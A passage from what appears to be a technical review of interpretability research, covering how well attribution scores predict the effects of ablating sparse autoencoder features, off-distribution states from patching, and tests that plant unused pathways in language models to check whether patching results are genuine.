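This failure arises partly because the scores explain a classifier trained on GPT-2's features, while the interventions measure GPT-2's own output. A classifier can use information that GPT-2 ignores. The signed scores have another problem, which is clearest for the logistic regression. A feature's average SHAP value in that model is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the 2,000 test sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the sign of that difference is mostly noise. The raw weights, which avoid this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the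 signed effects, compared with −0.05 for SHAP.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made 100 pairs of sentences by deleting the only sentiment word from a sentence, and another 100 by adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral one. They then used AUROC to measure how well the scores picked out the features whose activation had changed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, although GPT-2's logit difference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions.

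Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so that no single change is large enough to detect. Another possible reason is that SHAP was scoring the edited sentence, in which the deleted word's features are no longer active. The insertion result is less impressive than it looks, because SHAP values averaged over 2,000 other sentences also reached 0.792. The scores may simply favour features that are active in many sentences.

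### Gradients of the model's own output

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared how two kinds of score predict the effects of the same interventions. One score came from a linear probe fitted to how a feature's activation varies with the output across prompts. The other was the gradient of the model's own output, as in attribution patching. They used eleven tasks and four pairs of a language model and an autoencoder, drawn from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families.

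When removing a single feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe probably scores below 50% because it often predicts no change. For instance, a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for any feature that is active only at earlier tokens.

For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a standard discovery method ranked one feature of Gemma-2-9B first, but removing it barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration. In the main experiments, sets of features chosen by gradient had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe.

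They also proved that a better statistic can't solve the problem in general, because recorded activations show how the output varies only along the directions in which ordinary prompts move the activations. If an intervention moves an activation in some other direction, the same recordings are consistent with the output rising or falling by any amount. Computing gradients or running the intervention supplies the missing information.

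These results largely explain why Marks and colleagues did well with attribution scores and Xie and Al-Moubayed did not. A score predicts an intervention's effect fairly well if it comes from the output that the intervention changes and the change is small enough for a straight line to fit.

### Are the features necessary?

Other studies in 2026 removed features directly, without using attribution scores. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied features that respond to one word and its variants. The expected effect is obvious for these features, because removing one should lower the logit of its word. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, removing the feature lowered that logit significantly more than removing other features of similar strength.

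"Necessary" is a strong word for this result. Removing features for content nouns, which made up about half of the features tested, lowered the logit by an average of 0.063, reducing the odds of the word by about 6%. Removing features for numbers had a larger effect, lowering the logit by an average of 0.52.

The results also depended on the autoencoder. With LlamaScope, a set of autoencoders tested on Llama-based models, the word kept roughly its old rank in a prediction read directly from the same layer for 96% to 98% of the features. With another set, GemmaScope, this figure was 62% to 71% on two of the three Gemma models tested. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how the autoencoders were trained, but some of it may come from the language models, since the two sets were tested on different ones.

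Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". He trained a small autoencoder on GPT-2 small's activations on such prompts and found features that were active when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one of them lowered the logit difference by about 0.7 on prompts where its name was the answer and hardly changed it on other prompts. Removing fifteen together lowered the average logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still got 98% of the prompts right.

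Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways. Removing all fifteen features together is a weaker test of this than it sounds, because there were 16 names and most of the features were irrelevant to any given prompt. The result shows that the model usually doesn't need the most selective feature for a name. Among the ten features he examined most closely, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56), though ten is too few to establish a rule.

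A feature's effect can also change with the context. When Munigety rephrased the prompts, the features stayed nearly as active, but the effect of removing them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the changes across output logits. Few features pushed the logits in a consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features involved in copying words from the prompt. This difference is to be expected, because a feature that helps copy words must raise a different logit for each word.

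### States that no real input produces

All these experiments changed one feature, or a few, in a run that was otherwise intact. Corrupting everything else can create a much more unusual state. In Munigety's autoencoder, about 87 features were active at a time. Removing one leaves about 86, a combination that might occur in some other sentence, but keeping one and setting the others to zero leaves a single active feature, which probably never happens in real text. Later layers were not trained on such a state, so their response may be poor evidence of what the feature normally does.

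This objection applies more strongly to isolation than to removal if the corrupted values are zeros, averages or noise. If they come from a second real prompt, it applies almost equally to both, because each run then starts from a real state and changes one feature. It applies more strongly to tests of whole circuits. Marks and colleagues tested their circuits by setting every feature outside the circuit to its average over the dataset, and no sentence has average values for thousands of features at once.

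Grant and colleagues found that autoencoder reconstructions can also fall outside the normal range of activations, so dropping the error term can create an unnatural state before anyone changes a feature. They also note that some experiments multiply a feature's normal activation by as much as 15.

Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless if later layers ignore them, and pernicious if they activate a path that the model doesn't normally use. The same departure can be either, depending on the claim. For example, a change that doesn't affect the answer may still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer.

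One remedy is to add a penalty while searching for the part of an activation to patch, so that the patched states stay close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this made the states more natural without making the patches less successful. However, the penalty reduces all departures from natural states, not just the harmful ones.

### A direction that works through an unused path

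A patch can give exactly the expected answer by way of a path that real inputs leave inactive. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how this can happen when an experimenter patches a single direction instead of a whole component. The patched activation is

corrupted activation + (clean projection − corrupted projection) × v

where v is the direction, with length 1, and a projection is how far an activation extends along it.

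Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for the clean prompt and −1 for the corrupted one, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every real input, although later layers do use it. Patching either coordinate alone doesn't change the model's output.

Now suppose v is the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2. The clean activation (1, 0) projects to 1/√2 and the corrupted activation (−1, 0) projects to −1/√2, so the patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, which never happens naturally, and the output changes. An experimenter would conclude that the diagonal carries the relevant information, although the model uses neither coordinate on real inputs.

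Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that encodes whether "Mary" or "John" comes first in the sentence, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it produces the desired answer. In an MLP in layer 8, patching the direction that DAS found lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP raised it by 8%. They then removed the part of the direction that can't affect later layers. A genuine direction should have the same effect without that part, but the effect fell to 13.5%.

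A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching it had an effect of 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and the effect was still 127.5% without the unreadable part. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching directions is safer in the residual stream than inside an MLP.

The illusion may also explain why ROME edits succeed in layers where causal tracing does not locate the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching a single direction is equivalent to a ROME-style edit, so an edit can also work by activating an unused path.

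They expect such cases to be common. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed this in a reply. Autoencoder features should be less prone to such cases than directions found by DAS, since training an autoencoder doesn't reward changes to the model's answer. Picking the few features with the largest effects out of 32,768 is also a search, but a much narrower one than DAS performs.

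### Planting unused paths to test for them

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches work through an unused path. Liu and Chen therefore added such paths to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The paths stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After a successful patch, the researchers switched the paths off to see whether the patch had depended on them.

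One way to detect problematic patches is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. The library *reward-lens* (2026) flags activations by Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the average relative to the normal spread. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if the patch also changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference. But patching a feature that matters would also change the output.

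In Liu and Chen's tests, distance was a poor guide. Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model and task. The AUROC for distance to the nearest natural activation never exceeded 0.62. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", patches that worked through a planted path were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted path lets a small edit change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

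Looking at later layers gave better results. The test restricts each later MLP neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted path pushed neurons outside their normal ranges. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Comparing combinations of neurons helped in only some of these cases.

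DAS readily found the planted paths. In the "he" or "she" task, between 81% and 100% of its successes relied mostly on paths that pushed neurons out of range. A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut this share in GPT-2 from nearly all to under 5%. But when Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine information, at least 92% of its remaining successes in that task still depended on these planted paths, even with the penalty.

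The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. At most 0.8% of standard patching methods' successes depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS often succeeded even without the most important directions, and none of its 2,232 successes under the loosest restrictions depended on out-of-range neurons. This supports the view that the genuine information is spread over many directions. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of restricted DAS's successes on grammatical agreement depended on out-of-range neurons.

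The low rates are only partly reassuring because the test can miss misleading successes. In models with planted paths, it caught 80% to 94% of them when neurons left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. Liu and Chen also changed the residual stream at only one token position per run, so the rates may not stay low when an experimenter corrupts nearly every feature.
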